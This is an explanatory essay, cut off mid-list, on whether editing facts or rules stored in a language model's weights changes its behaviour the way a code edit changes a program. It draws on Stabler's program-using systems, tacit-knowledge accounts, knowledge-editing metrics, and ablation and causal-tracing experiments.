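# Whether edits to stored rules or facts in language models change behaviour as program edits would

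## What would an edit do in a program, and what can be edited in a language model?

A large language model is a neural network trained to continue text. After training, its answers fit many facts and rules, such as which city is the capital of France, how to form a plural, and how to average two numbers. Researchers have found ways to change one such fact or rule in a trained model without training it again from scratch, which they call knowledge editing. This can be compared to editing software, where a programmer changes a line and can work out from the line itself what the program will now do. How far the comparison holds depends on what an edit does in a program, which a very small program can show.

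Suppose the program contains a function, `geomean(a, b)`, that returns the geometric mean, √(ab). A programmer replaces the multiplication sign with a plus sign, so the function returns √(a+b) instead. For 16 and 9, the answer changes from 12 to 5, and for 4 and 12, it changes from about 6.93 to 4. The new rule is mathematically wrong, which is useful here because nobody would get 5 from knowing what a geometric mean is. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses the same change to test language models, for the same reason.

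Other routines call `geomean`. One finds the side of the square with the same area as a given rectangle, and another multiplies that side by four to get the perimeter. For a 16 by 9 rectangle, the perimeter changes from 48 to 20, although the perimeter code is unchanged. A check on whether the geometric mean exceeds 10 changes from true to false, and its negation from false to true. The arithmetic mean stays at 12.5 because that routine never calls `geomean`. If the programmer puts the old line back, all the old results return.

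The program-edit test compares what changes and what stays the same in some system after an edit with what the same edit would change and leave alone in a program. The example gives it five parts:

- The edit takes effect: the function returns 5 for 16 and 9.
- It reaches every use of the rule, including inputs that nobody tried when making the edit.
- It combines with other operations. Multiplying, comparing and negating work on the new value just as they did on the old one.
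- It spares whatever does not depend on the changed line.
- Restoring the line undoes it.

Anyone who has both versions of the program can work out how their outputs will differ before running them, including in cases that are not obvious. For 2 and 2 the answer stays at 2, because 2×2 and 2+2 are both 4, so a tester who picked only that pair would not notice the edit. For −4 and −9 the old line returned 6, while the new one needs the square root of −13 and fails. An edit that causes this failure still passes the test of behaving like a program edit, because the failure follows from the new line.

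### Programs that hold a rule more than once

Real software may do the same calculation in more than one place. A second programmer may have needed a geometric mean in another file and typed the formula again, or computed it by averaging logarithms, which also gives 12. Editing `geomean` does not change that routine. In *Do Code Clones Matter?*, Juergens, Deissenboeck and colleagues (2017) studied duplicated code in commercial and open-source systems. They found that programmers very often change the copies inconsistently, and they identified a significant number of faults caused by this.

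Compilers, which turn source code into code a machine can run, also make copies that no programmer typed. One example comes from *DCL59-J. Do not apply public final to constants whose value might change*, a Java coding rule published by the Software Engineering Institute (SEI) at Carnegie Mellon University. One file defines a constant, VERSION, as 1, and a second file prints it. A developer changes the 1 to a 2 and recompiles only the first file. The program still prints "You are using version 1", because the compiler had put the number itself into the second file's compiled code. Oracle's *Binary Compatibility*, a chapter of the Java specification, confirms that code compiled earlier keeps the old value until someone recompiles it. Both documents recommend having the second file call a shared function that returns the value, which leaves one place to edit.

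Compilers can do the same with whole functions. *An Inline Function is As Fast As a Macro*, from the manual for the widely used compiler GCC, describes inlining, in which the compiler puts a function's code directly into the code of its callers. This usually affects only speed, so people may not notice the copies until they try to change one. *Kernel Probes (Kprobes)*, by Keniston, Panchamukhi and Hiramatsu, documents a tool for intervening in a running Linux kernel. It warns that a probe placed in an inlined function does not reach the other inlined instances, and that the compiler may inline a function without being asked.

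So a system can fail a program-edit test and still contain a program, because it may hold several copies of the edited rule. The Java software still has a version constant, even though it kept reporting "version 1" after the edit. A leftover copy also tends to produce a recognisable pattern. The logarithm routine keeps giving 12 for 16 and 9 and 6.93 for 4 and 12, and it follows the old rule for every input until someone edits it too. Leftover copies are a less good explanation when answers follow the new rule for some pairs of numbers and the old rule for others, despite the same wording and the same route through the system.

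There is a limit to explaining a failed edit by saying that the model holds other copies of the rule. A program could store a table of 10,000 answers, one for each ordered pair of whole numbers from 1 to 100, and its outputs on those inputs would match the function's. Changing the entry for 16 and 9 would change only that answer, and 9 and 16 would still give 12. The table holds only the rule's results, though one could describe it as 10,000 copies of the rule. Anyone who explains a failed edit by copies therefore needs some account of how many there are and where.

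The problem is probably worse for language models than for ordinary software. A programmer can edit the source and recompile everything, which changes all the compiler's copies. The nearest thing a trained model has to source text is its training data, and nobody can change one line of that and regenerate the same model with only that line altered. Changing the model's numbers is therefore closer to patching compiled code. There is also reason to expect duplicates, because Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* describes models with many independent clusters of components that do the same job.

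### What a language model computes

Most language models use a design called the transformer. Its input is text split into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. For every token in the vocabulary, the model computes the probability that it comes next. In an example from Millière and Buckner's *The Philosophy of Language Models* (2026), a model given "To be or not to" might assign the highest probability to "be". The software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, repeating these steps to produce an answer of any length.

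Each token becomes a vector, which is a list of numbers. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines a 32-layer model in which each vector has 4,096 entries. The vectors pass through the layers in order, and each layer has two main parts, attention and an MLP. Attention moves information between positions by computing, for each token, a weighted mixture of information from other tokens, with larger weights for the more relevant ones. In Millière and Buckner's sentence "The student chose the class because it was easy", attention can bring information about "class" to the position of "it". The MLP then processes each position separately. Both parts add their output to the vector at each position. After the last layer, a matrix turns the vector at the last position into a score for every token, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities.

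*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) explains that attention at a given position draws only on that position and earlier ones. In the prompt "The geometric mean of 16 and 9 is", the vector at "mean" cannot depend on 16 or 9, which come later, so the model has to combine the rule and the numbers at a later position. Only the last position has access to the whole input. Likewise, a new rule placed after a question leaves the question's vectors unchanged and can affect only the vectors from that point on.

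The MLP layer deserves a closer look because most fact edits target it. Leaving out some details, it computes

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = g(x\,W_{\text{in}})\,W_{\text{out}}$$

where x is the vector at one position, W_in and W_out are large tables of numbers, and g is a simple non-linear function that acts on each number separately. Ferrando and colleagues describe a reading of this formula as a memory. Each column of W_in works as a detector for some pattern in x. The better the match, the more of the corresponding row of W_out the layer adds to the running total. To take an invented case, a pattern for the Eiffel Tower might bring in a row that makes "Paris" more likely. If facts sit in the network like that, a fact has something like an address, and an editor can hope to change what the layer returns there.

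Many of the largest current models split the MLP layer into "experts", with a router that sends each token to only a few of them. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) lists Mixtral 8×7B, which uses two of its eight experts, and 12.9 billion of its 46.7 billion weights, for each token. If two wordings of a question went to different experts, an edit to one expert could change the answer to only one wording, which is the same problem that copies cause.

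The numbers in W_in, W_out and the attention matrices are the model's weights. Training sets them, and they are the same for every input. The model's activations are the vectors it computes afresh for each input. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them over enormous amounts of text, making the correct next token slightly more likely each time. Further training on sample conversations and human rankings of answers then turns the model into an assistant. Nobody writes the rule for the geometric mean into the weights as a line of code. The finished network may contain a representation of such a rule that controls its computation, or it may comply with the rule only because of how it is built. This distinction goes back to the philosopher and linguist Edward Stabler.

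### Weights, activations and prompt

A language model might hold a rule in its weights, its prompt or its activations, and someone might change the rule in any of these places. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) compares the model's behaviour to a path across a landscape. Further training reshapes the landscape, a prompt changes the starting point, and steering, which adds something to the activations while the model runs, deflects the path along the way.

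The rule for the geometric mean can be edited in the prompt by adding a sentence such as "In this conversation, the geometric mean of a and b is √(a+b)". A person can read the rule there, unlike in the other two places, and deleting the sentence removes it. A program edit replaces the old line, but adding this sentence leaves the weights unchanged. The model then has two conflicting rules available, and the edit works only if the model follows the one in the prompt each time the question comes up.

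To change activations, a researcher adds a vector at a chosen layer or replaces an activation with one from another run. The change lasts only as long as the researcher keeps applying it. Changing the weights looks most like saving a new version of a source file, because the change applies to every later input, including those nobody anticipated. *Transmuting prompts into weights* (2025) places prompts, activation vectors and weights on a scale from volatile through transient to rigid.

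Anyone who kept a model's old weights can reverse further training by loading them again, though Ostermann and colleagues call such training hard to reverse. Undoing one edit among many is harder. A programmer can often restore line 40 of a program and keep a change to line 90. An editing method usually computes each weight change with the earlier ones already in place, so subtracting an early change may disrupt the later ones.

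### How researchers score an edit

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Editing Large Language Models*, define a successful edit through its scope, the set of inputs that it ought to affect. Write f for the model before the edit and y_e for the new answer. The edited model should then satisfy

$$f_{\text{edited}}(x) = \begin{cases} y_e & \text{if } x \text{ is in scope} \\ f(x) & \text{if } x \text{ is out of scope} \end{cases}$$

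Researchers commonly use three measures to evaluate edits. Reliability is the share of edits for which the model's most probable answer to the edited prompt is the new one. Generalisation is the same share for rewordings of the prompt. Locality is the share of unrelated prompts for which the edit leaves the model's prediction unchanged. Because locality compares the edited model with the old one, even a wrong answer to an unrelated question should stay the same. *A Survey on Knowledge Editing of Neural Networks* (2023) notes that reliability is also called efficacy, generalisation is also called paraphrase, and locality is also called specificity.

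The formula assigns the same answer, y_e, to every input in scope. That suits a fact and its rewordings, but a rule like the one in the geometric-mean program gives 5 for one pair of numbers and 4 for another. The program-edit test would have to replace y_e with whatever the edited program returns for x. A score on that test also means little unless the model could apply the old rule before the edit. If it could not work out √48 then, a wrong answer for √(4+12) afterwards may be a failure of arithmetic rather than a failed edit.

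Propagation, the spread of an edit to answers that follow from it, is closer to what the program does. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) introduced the idea as "ripple effects", and *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) gives examples with the musician Prince. If an edit gives Prince a new sibling, the model should answer a question about the profession of Prince's sibling with the new sibling's profession. Since Prince founded Paisley Park Records, the model should also name the new sibling when asked for the sibling of that label's founder. Both are multi-hop questions, which require combining two or more facts. Yao and colleagues use the related term portability, which also covers reversed questions and other names for the same subject.

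Prince's mother, by contrast, is supposed to stay the same, and *The Anatomy of an Edit* uses a question about her to check that the edit has not spread too far. But full siblings share a mother, so adding a sibling could mean that a fact about one of their mothers should change too. The ripple-effects paper acknowledges that it is unclear how to determine automatically which facts an edit should affect. For `geomean`, running the two versions side by side shows which results should change, so rules with exact consequences make a cleaner test than facts about people.

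Some scoring methods can make an edit look more program-like than it is. *PropMEND* (2025) reports that the edit itself contains the word-for-word answer to 31.9% of the propagation questions in its test set. A model can get these right by copying, so the paper scores them separately. *KLOD* (2026) follows an older protocol, known as teacher forcing, that counts correct tokens instead of whole answers. The tester supplies the correct beginning of an answer and checks the model's next token, so a model can earn partial credit for an answer it would never have produced by itself.

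Yao and colleagues also describe the default procedure as making one edit, testing it, and rolling it back before the next. Scores from that procedure apply to a model with one edit, whereas a program in use has thousands, each made on top of earlier ones.

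## When does a system execute a stored program?

Long before language models, psychologists and linguists argued about whether the brain contains rules in the way a computer contains a program. People form questions and plurals as if they were following rules, though most could not state them. In *Issues in the Foundations of Cognitive Psychology*, an MIT doctoral thesis, Stabler (1981) tried to specify what would make the comparison with a programmed computer true. The thesis separates three easily confused claims: a system may give the same outputs as a program, it may also go through the program's steps to produce them, or it may contain a representation of the program that controls those steps. Stabler calls a system program-using only in the third case.

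### A program for the greatest common divisor

Stabler's main example is a short program in a simple language that the logician Dana Scott proposed in 1967. It starts with two positive whole numbers, x and y, and its answer is whatever x is when it halts. With the operations put into words, it looks like this:

```
START: go to L1
L1: if x = y, go to L5; otherwise go to L2
L2: if x > y, go to L4; otherwise go to L3
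L3: swap x and y, then go to L4
L4: replace x with x − y, then go to L1
L5: halt
```

This is Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor. Any number that divides both x and y also divides their difference, so the subtraction in L4 never changes the greatest common divisor. Starting from (6, 4), x is larger, so the program goes to L4, which leaves (2, 4). Now x is smaller, so L3 swaps the numbers to give (4, 2), and L4 leaves (2, 2). The numbers are now equal, so the program halts with the answer 2.

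Stabler does not edit the program, but a small edit shows how a tester could miss a change. If L4 leads to L5 instead of back to L1, the program subtracts once and stops, so 9 and 3 give 6, where the original went on to (3, 3) and gave 3. The edited program returns the difference between any two unequal numbers. Equal numbers never reach L4, so 5 and 5 still give 5, not 0. The numbers 6 and 4 also give the same result, 2, in both versions.

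If we restore L4 and send L3 to L1 instead, the program repeats both tests after every swap. The swap has already put the larger number first, so the tests always lead on to L4 and every answer stays the same. Starting at L1, the program now executes ten instructions for 6 and 4 before it halts, up from eight. Comparing answers therefore cannot reveal this edit, but timing the program might.

### Computing a program and using one

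On Stabler's definition, a physical system computes the divisor program if one could pair each possible content of the program's memory with a different physical state of the system, so that physical laws take the system through those states in the program's order. A device in the state for (6, 4) must then pass through the states for (2, 4), (4, 2) and (2, 2). This must hold for every run of the program, so matching it on one pair of numbers is not enough.

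Using the program takes more. Stabler gives four conditions, which come to this:

1. The system has a distinct physical state for each content of the program's memory, as before.
2. It also has physical states that encode the program's instructions, apart from the start and halt lines.
3. It has a control mechanism, whose states determine which encoded instruction takes effect.
4. Physical laws take the system from one memory state to the next because it is in the state that encodes the relevant instruction, and that state has this influence because of the control mechanism.

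In a typical digital computer, the control mechanism includes the program counter, a register whose contents determine which instruction comes next. The fourth condition is the most important because it rules out a program that is merely present, such as one on a disk while the computer does something else. Stabler discusses a biological case of information that is present but unused. The nervous system of a locust accurately encodes the position of its wings, yet when researchers blocked this signal and substituted random input, the insect flew as well as before.

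Systems that compute a program without using a representation of it are what Stabler calls direct systems. One of them consists of Mars and the Sun. Newton's law gives the gravitational force between them as

$$F = \frac{G\,m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

where G is a constant, m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, and r is the distance between them. As Mars moves from the nearest point of its orbit to the farthest, r grows and F shrinks. Now take a program that repeatedly adds a metre to r and works out the new F. Mars and the Sun compute that program, and an astronomer with good enough instruments could in principle read solutions to Newton's equation off the sky. Stabler calls the scheme wildly impractical. But nothing in Mars or the Sun encodes the equation and makes the planet obey it.

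The other example is an electronic circuit that adds two numbers. One box adds 1 to the first number, another takes 1 from the second, and a third tests whether the second has reached 0. An engineer wires the boxes together in the pattern of the program's flowchart, so that signals loop until the test succeeds. The circuit goes through every step of the program but contains no instructions. An engineer could do the same for any program in the language, and Stabler concludes that a direct system could compute any program that a program-using system computes. So we cannot tell from behaviour alone which kind of system we have. Even a record of the memory states would not be enough, since the circuit passes through the same states.

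The computer that runs a language model is certainly a program-using system, but its program is the software that multiplies vectors by weights, and the weights are data for that software. Stabler allows for layers, in which one program simulates a machine that runs another, so the model might use a program of its own on top of the software. The weights might seem to be that program, since they determine nearly everything about the model's answers.

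Stabler rejects a similar idea, that any data can count as a program. Nothing in the description of the adding circuit supplies a control state that would make the voltages for the inputs 2 and 3 act as an encoded instruction to produce their sum. Whether something counts as a program depends on the mechanism by which it governs the system, regardless of how much it governs. A trained network may have weights that encode instructions and a learned part that selects and applies them, but somebody would have to find that part. A prompt looks more like a stored program because people can read the instructions in it, but the same question about control applies.

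### What an edit can show about the system

The four conditions concern one program at a time. A machine could meet all four for the divisor program and fail to run any other, so the conditions do not establish what would happen if somebody changed an encoded instruction. Stabler's definition of using a programming language addresses this by requiring that a system can run a substantial number of the programs in the language, for example every program with fewer than 1,000 instructions, and that the conditions hold for each of them.

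Stabler does not discuss edit tests, but this definition implies one. Suppose a machine can run both the original divisor program and the version in which L4 leads to the halt line. Putting it into the states that encode the second version must then make it return 6 for 9 and 3, and the difference for every other unequal pair that fits in its memory. If it still returns 3 for 9 and 3, either the edit did not write the new program or the machine does not use the language.

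Stabler's definition does not guarantee that the edit will be small. The two versions share every line except L4, but a machine could encode the shared lines differently in each and still satisfy the definition. Programmers can usually patch a single line because ordinary computers store a given instruction in much the same form whatever surrounds it. A trained network might not, in which case changing only a few of its weights could produce neither the old program nor the new one.

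Passing an edit test does not prove that a system uses a stored program, either. The divisor program could be built as a circuit of boxes and wires. If an engineer unplugs the wire that runs from the subtraction box back to the first test and plugs it into the output instead, the circuit gives 6 for 9 and 3, as the edited program does. The circuit contains no instructions, and it passes because it has a separate part for each line of the program. If a language model passes such a test, the result is therefore better evidence for separate parts than for stored instructions. This is mostly good news for anyone who wants to edit a model, because the model would not need to contain anything like a text of its rules for edits to work.

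### The dispute over grammar

Stabler developed the distinction to apply it to Noam Chomsky's theory that people have a mental representation of their language's grammar and use it when they speak and listen. In *How are grammars represented?*, Stabler (1983) examined three sources of evidence for the theory and argued that none shows that a grammar governs the brain as a program governs a computer.

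One possible source of evidence for a stored program is linguistic ability. Speakers agree about which phrases can move to the front of a sentence to form a question, and a grammar with the right rules accounts for their judgements. Stabler's answer is that a brain that computes the rules directly, without a stored program, would produce the same judgements. Chomsky had challenged critics to offer another account of why speech accords with rules. Direct computation provides one, and it may be the better account because it is typically faster than executing a stored program.

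Another source of evidence is the form of the rules. If all human grammars contain rules written in a certain way, then written rules must exist. Stabler replies that linguists can restate most such claims as claims about what the rules do. Suppose some rules always apply before others. A linguist could mark the early rules with the letter C and require every other rule to wait until the C rules have applied. The linguist could also just say which operations come first, which does not require any symbols in the head.

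The remaining source is how children learn to talk. Chomsky had described the child as testing possible grammars against the speech it hears, which seems to require representations of those grammars. By the time of the thesis, he had changed his account to one in which experience sets the parameters of a core grammar the child already has. Stabler thought it less obvious that this version needs a represented grammar.

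Stabler concluded that the claim of a stored grammar lacked support, not that it was false. The same caution applies to language models. If a model always forms plurals correctly, it probably computes something like the rule for plurals, but this tells us little about whether it stores the rule the way a program does.

The journal printed commentaries alongside the article. In *On levels*, Morton accepted the main point, that a description of what a system does never settles how the system does it. The linguist Thomas Roeper objected that Stabler had an "excessive affection for the computer metaphor". He argued that linguistic theory was still partly intuitive and left some notions open on purpose, so nobody should expect its terms to hold up when defined exactly. Roeper hoped for a natural fit between grammars and models of the nervous system, but admitted that no one knew what "natural"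 meant. He may have been right about linguistics in 1983, but a fit this loose is not much use for predicting which answers an edit will change.

Another commentator compared the brain to a video game console. An arcade machine plays only Pac-Man unless somebody alters its circuits, while an Atari console plays whatever cartridge is inserted. People with similar brains speak thousands of languages, so perhaps the principles common to all languages are in the circuits and each language is like a cartridge. By Stabler's standard, the console does use a programming language. But a brain might instead learn a language by rewiring itself, more like an arcade machine that can alter its own circuits. Training a neural network also changes the network itself, so the fact that one network design can learn French or Japanese is not evidence that it reads the language from stored rules.

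In a later reply, *The psychological relevance of transformational grammar*, Berwick and Weinberg (1985) argued that a grammar is psychologically relevant if it limits the possible designs for a parser, the mechanism that works out the structure of a sentence. They also proposed, as a working hypothesis, that a single representation of the language serves understanding, speaking and learning, and they put the burden of proof on anyone who prefers separate ones. If they are right, changing a rule should change both how a person speaks and how that person understands speech. With separate representations, one could change without the other, as when a programmer edits only one of two copies of a function.

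### Executing a program without storing it

Stabler's requirements may be too strict for some purposes. In the dissertation *The Role of Programs in Connectionist Explanations of Cognition*, Martin Roth (2003) argued that a neural network was executing a program, although it seemed to have the relevant abilities without doing so. ("Connectionist" is an older name for work with networks of many simple connected units.) A program explains an ability by breaking it down into smaller operations and specifying how they depend on each other. For Roth, this functional structure explains the ability, and very different causal structures can realise it, so any system that realises it executes the program. Roth argued that the operations do not have to take place one after another, as people had assumed, because a network could preserve the structure in other ways, for example geometrically.

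Roth requires the structure to preserve counterfactuals, which are facts about what would have happened if something had been different. In the divisor program, the first subtraction turns (6, 4) into (2, 4). If the result had been (3, 4), the final answer would have been 1. A network that executes the program in Roth's sense should presumably have something that corresponds to this intermediate pair, and changing it to correspond to (3, 4) should make the network answer 1. Causal abstraction, which compares interventions on a network with interventions on an algorithm, builds on much the same idea.

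The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini disagreed in *Connectionist Computation* (2007). He started from three claims that cannot all be true: typical connectionist systems compute, computing requires executing a program, and connectionist systems do not execute programs. Piccinini explained in a blog post about the paper that Roth, who had published the argument as an article in 2005, avoided the contradiction by saying that the networks do execute programs. Piccinini instead gave up the claim that computing requires executing a program.

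Piccinini (2008), in *Some neural networks compute, others don't*, distinguishes networks that compute in the classical way, networks that compute in a non-classical way, and networks that do not compute at all. An ordinary digital computer, which is a very large network of logic gates, belongs to the first group, and brains may well belong to the last. So calling something a neural network does not settle whether it executes programs.

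Part of this dispute is about the word "execute". Roth would presumably say that the circuit of boxes and wires executes the divisor program, and Stabler would say that it computes the program without using it, but they could agree on every fact about the circuit. The accounts differ in what they predict about edits. Roth's account supports predictions about changing an intermediate result, which in a language model would mean changing activations. It gives no reason to think that changing a few weights could replace one line of the program, because the network may have no part that corresponds to that line. Piccinini's account makes no general prediction about edits, since a network that computes without a program has no program to edit.

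### Rules as common causes

The philosophers Gareth Evans and Martin Davies looked for something between a stored rule and a mere description of behaviour. In *Semantic theory and tacit knowledge*, Evans (1981) imagined a language with ten names, a to j, and ten predicates, F to O. Each sentence joins one name to one predicate, so there are a hundred sentences. The names "a" and "b" stand for John and Harry, and the predicates "F" and "G" mean bald and happy, so "Fa" means that John is bald.

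One theory of this language lists the meaning of each of its hundred sentences. Another gives a meaning to each of the twenty words and adds a rule for combining a name with a predicate. Both assign the same meanings to all hundred sentences, so a speaker's understanding of them fits both theories equally well. Evans looked instead at what causes the speaker's abilities. A single state of the speaker may be involved in understanding all ten sentences about John, or the speaker may have a separate state for every sentence, like somebody who has memorised a phrasebook.

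These possibilities lead to different results when a speaker learns new sentences, is injured or has a state changed. A speaker with a state for each word who has learned "Fa" and "Gb" should be able to understand "Ga" and "Fb" without further teaching. If an injury destroys the state for "a", the speaker should lose all ten sentences about John and keep the other ninety. Changing the state so that "a" stands for Peter should change the same ten. Changing "F" as well would bring the total to nineteen, because "Fa" contains both words. In the phrasebook speaker, each of these changes would have to happen sentence by sentence. On this view, a speaker tacitly knows a rule if all the behaviour the rule covers has one common cause, whether or not anything in the speaker's head spells the rule out.

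This is very close to the program-edit test, and it does not require a stored text. The circuit of boxes and wires would pass, while a table of 10,000 answers would fail.

Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, applies Davies's version of the idea to language models. Davies set three conditions for a network to tacitly know a rule. Its inputs and outputs must have meanings. Inputs that are alike in meaning must lead to their outputs through a common causal factor. Those inputs must also share some property that makes the network use that factor. In Budding's illustration, a network answers "Paris" or "Berlin" to questions about tourist attractions. If it satisfies the conditions, its answers to all questions about the Eiffel Tower depend on one internal structure, so changing that structure changes them all. If the network has instead memorised the answer to each question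 separately, an edit would change only one answer at a time.

Davies himself doubted that networks with distributed representations, which spread each item over many units, could meet the last condition. In such a network, the pattern for "coffee" in "drinking coffee" may differ from the pattern in "a cup of coffee", so inputs about coffee may not all share a single property. Budding answers that language models meet a weaker condition. Words with similar meanings get vectors that lie close together, which can lead the model to process them similarly.

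This weaker condition is probably too weak, because closeness comes in degrees, and a later layer can treat two nearby vectors differently if they fall on opposite sides of a boundary it draws. Budding's argument therefore depends mainly on experiments. The most important are by Kevin Meng and colleagues, who altered the weights of an MLP layer so that a model would answer that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. Its answers to rewordings of the question mostly changed too, while unrelated answers mostly stayed the same. Budding takes this as preliminary evidence that the layer acts as a common causal factor.

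An edit might also succeed by adding a new influence strong enough to override the old one, and its success would then show little about how the model had produced "Paris" before. Budding reports a finding that strengthens this worry: when Peter Hase and colleagues repeated the work, edits elsewhere in the network succeeded about as well as edits where Meng's method had located the fact. Budding also mentions that the common factor may extend over several layers, and that the same units may take part in several unrelated predictions. Rewordings are also a fairly easy test, whereas in Evans's language a change to "a" has to show up in combination with every predicate, including ones that nobody had in mind when making the change.

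### Networks without separate beliefs

Evans and Davies leave open whether a given network has common causes that match its rules. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, argued that some networks have no common causes that match beliefs. They started from propositional modularity, their name for the ordinary assumption that beliefs are functionally discrete states that have meanings and cause behaviour.

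Because beliefs are discrete, someone can gain or lose one at a time. Henry might wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. We can also ask which belief someone used on a given occasion. Suppose Inspector Clouseau knows that the village hotel is closed for the season and that the morning train no longer runs. A butler says that he stayed at the hotel and came back on that train. Clouseau could use either belief, or both, to infer that the butler is lying, and ordinarily we assume there is a fact about which he used.

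Older models of memory fit these assumptions. In one type, each proposition is a node with labelled links to the concepts it involves, and a researcher can delete one node without changing the rest. But the networks that Ramsey and colleagues had in mind spread each proposition over many weights, and each weight helps store many propositions. No part of such a network corresponds to one belief, so an editor seems to have nothing to delete.

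They concluded that if the mind works like these networks, beliefs as we ordinarily think of them do not exist. They did not argue that the mind does work this way, and they expected some critics to use the argument as a reason to reject the networks. In *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, Frances Egan calls their argument the most widely debated one from connectionism to the view that there are no beliefs.

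*Connectionism isn't magic*, a reply in the journal *Minds and Machines*, objects that the argument relies on the lack of easily identifiable symbols inside the network. On this view, such networks can supplement an explanation in terms of beliefs without competing with it. The objection is worth taking seriously because information can be spread across a network and still be separately editable.

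Editing a network's weights can change one answer without changing another, even when the two answers are not stored separately. For example, a made-up network has two weights, and its output is the first input times the first weight, plus the second input times the second weight. Question A is the input (1, 1) and question B is (1, −1). With weights of 4 and 2, the answer to A is 4 + 2 = 6 and the answer to B is 4 − 2 = 2. Both weights contribute to both answers. If the weights are changed to 6 and 4, the answer to A becomes 10, and the answer to B is still 2.

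One can even ask which stored answer the network used, as in the Clouseau example. Setting the weights to 3 and 3 changes B's answer to 0 and leaves A's at its original 6, so the stored answer to B plays no part in answering A. Ramsey and colleagues could say that the network still has no discrete state to call a belief. But someone who wants to edit the network cares more about what the edit changes than about whether the belief has a location.

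The trick cannot keep every other answer fixed. Suppose question C is the input (1, 0), whose answer is the first weight. The edit to A unintentionally changes C's answer from 4 to 6. With two weights, only two answers can vary independently, so any further question must overlap with the others. Language models have billions of weights, but they also store a very large number of facts. The argument of Ramsey and colleagues therefore gives a reason to expect side effects, though it does not rule out clean edits. Only experiments can show how large the side effects are.

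| Account | What should happen after an edit |
|---|---|
| Stabler, system that uses a programming language | Once the system encodes the new program, all its outputs are those of the new program. The change to the encoding may be large. |
| Stabler, direct system | It depends on the construction. Moving a wire can match a program edit, but Mars and the Sun have no line to change. |
| Roth | Changing an intermediate result has the effects that the program implies. Replacing a single line may be impossible. |
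| Piccinini | No general prediction, because the network may compute without a program. |
| Evans and Davies, applied by Budding | Changing the common cause changes everything the rule covers and nothing else. |
| Ramsey and colleagues | In a distributed network, changing one belief tends to disturb others. |

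## How can an experiment show that a stored rule or fact drives the output?

The philosophical accounts differ mainly over what causes a system's answers, and language models make causes convenient to study. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz et al., 2023) points out that researchers know every weight in a model, can read all its activations at once, and can change any of them and quickly see what happens. Finding causes is still difficult because a model has an enormous number of parts, and almost none has an obvious meaning.

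### Information that the model does not use

Researchers often begin by decoding a property, such as the gender of a sentence's subject, from a model's activations. They run the model on many prompts, record the activations at one place, and train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the property from them. If the probe succeeds on new prompts, the activations contain information about the property, but the model may not use that information.

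*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses a thought experiment to show that a probe can read information a model does not use. A language model gains one extra neuron, which has the value −1 when the subject is masculine and +1 when it is feminine. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so it cannot change the model's outputs, but a probe could read the subject's gender from it without error. Similarly, Stabler's locust flew just as well without its accurate signal for wing position.

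A powerful probe can also compute a value itself instead of reading it from the model. If a model's activations contain the numbers 16 and 9, a large enough probe could learn to compute their geometric mean and output 12, even if the model never calculated it.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) sets three conditions for saying that an internal state represents something. The state must carry information about it, the system must use that information in the task, and it must be possible for the state to be wrong. Decoding tests only the first condition. The third suggests a better experiment, which is to make the state wrong on purpose and check whether the output goes wrong in the corresponding way.

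### Removing a part

In ablation, the simplest intervention, a researcher removes or neutralises a component while the model runs and sees which answers change. The researcher has to replace the component's output with something, and the choice affects the result. As an invented example, suppose a component outputs 21 on prompts about France and 19 on prompts about Italy, and later layers use only the difference from 20.

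- Zero ablation replaces the output with 0. This is so far from 20 that later layers may fail on every prompt, so the component can look essential to tasks that have nothing to do with France or Italy.
- Mean ablation uses the average over many prompts, which is 20 here. This erases the difference between the countries and leaves the rest alone. With thousands of numbers instead of one, though, the average may be a combination that no real prompt produces.
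- Resample ablation uses the component's output on some other prompt, such as 19 in place of 21. Each value is one the component really produces, but the result depends on which prompt supplied it. McGrath and colleagues took replacements from 15 other prompts and still found a lot of variation between them.

If the answer gets worse after an ablation, the answer depended on the ablated component, at least with that replacement. This does not show what the component contributes. Deleting the code that reads in a and b would also stop `geomean` from working, although that code contains no formula. Researchers therefore need to check whether the ablation damages only the behaviour that the supposed rule covers.

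An ablation that does nothing is harder to interpret. McGrath and colleagues tested a model with 7 billion weights on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played (baseball). They measured each layer's effect on the score of the model's most probable answer in two ways. A layer's direct effect is what its own output adds to the score while everything else stays fixed. Its total effect is the change in the score when they ablate the layer and let the rest of the network respond.

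For most prompts and layers, the total effect of an ablation was smaller than its direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, because an ablation can also disrupt later layers. Ablating the attention part of layer 18, for example, made the attention part of layer 20 contribute more than it normally does. This is called the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when one was cut off. Some late MLP layers, which normally lower the leading answer's score, also lowered it less once a layer that supported the answer was removed. In the middle of the network, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score. If removing a layer directly lowers an answer's score by 10 points, later layers might restore 7 of them, and someone who looked only at the final score would report a loss of 3.

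Dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns to manage without them, can't explain why this model copes with losing a component, because the model was trained without it. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that ordinary training may occasionally break a component by accident, which would favour networks that can cope.

In self-repair, a backup is more like an error handler, which does little until something fails, whereas the duplicated code discussed earlier runs whenever its own callers need it. Watching the model work normally may therefore not reveal the backup. If someone deletes a fact from one layer, another layer could start supplying it, so a weak effect from removing a single part is poor evidence that the part was unimportant.

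### Restoring an answer

Causal tracing works in the opposite direction. It damages the input and looks for internal states that bring the answer back. Kevin Meng and colleagues, whose edit moved the Eiffel Tower to Rome, developed the method in 2022 to find where a model recalls a fact. It uses three runs of the same prompt, for example "The Eiffel Tower is in":

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally, and the researcher saves all the activations.
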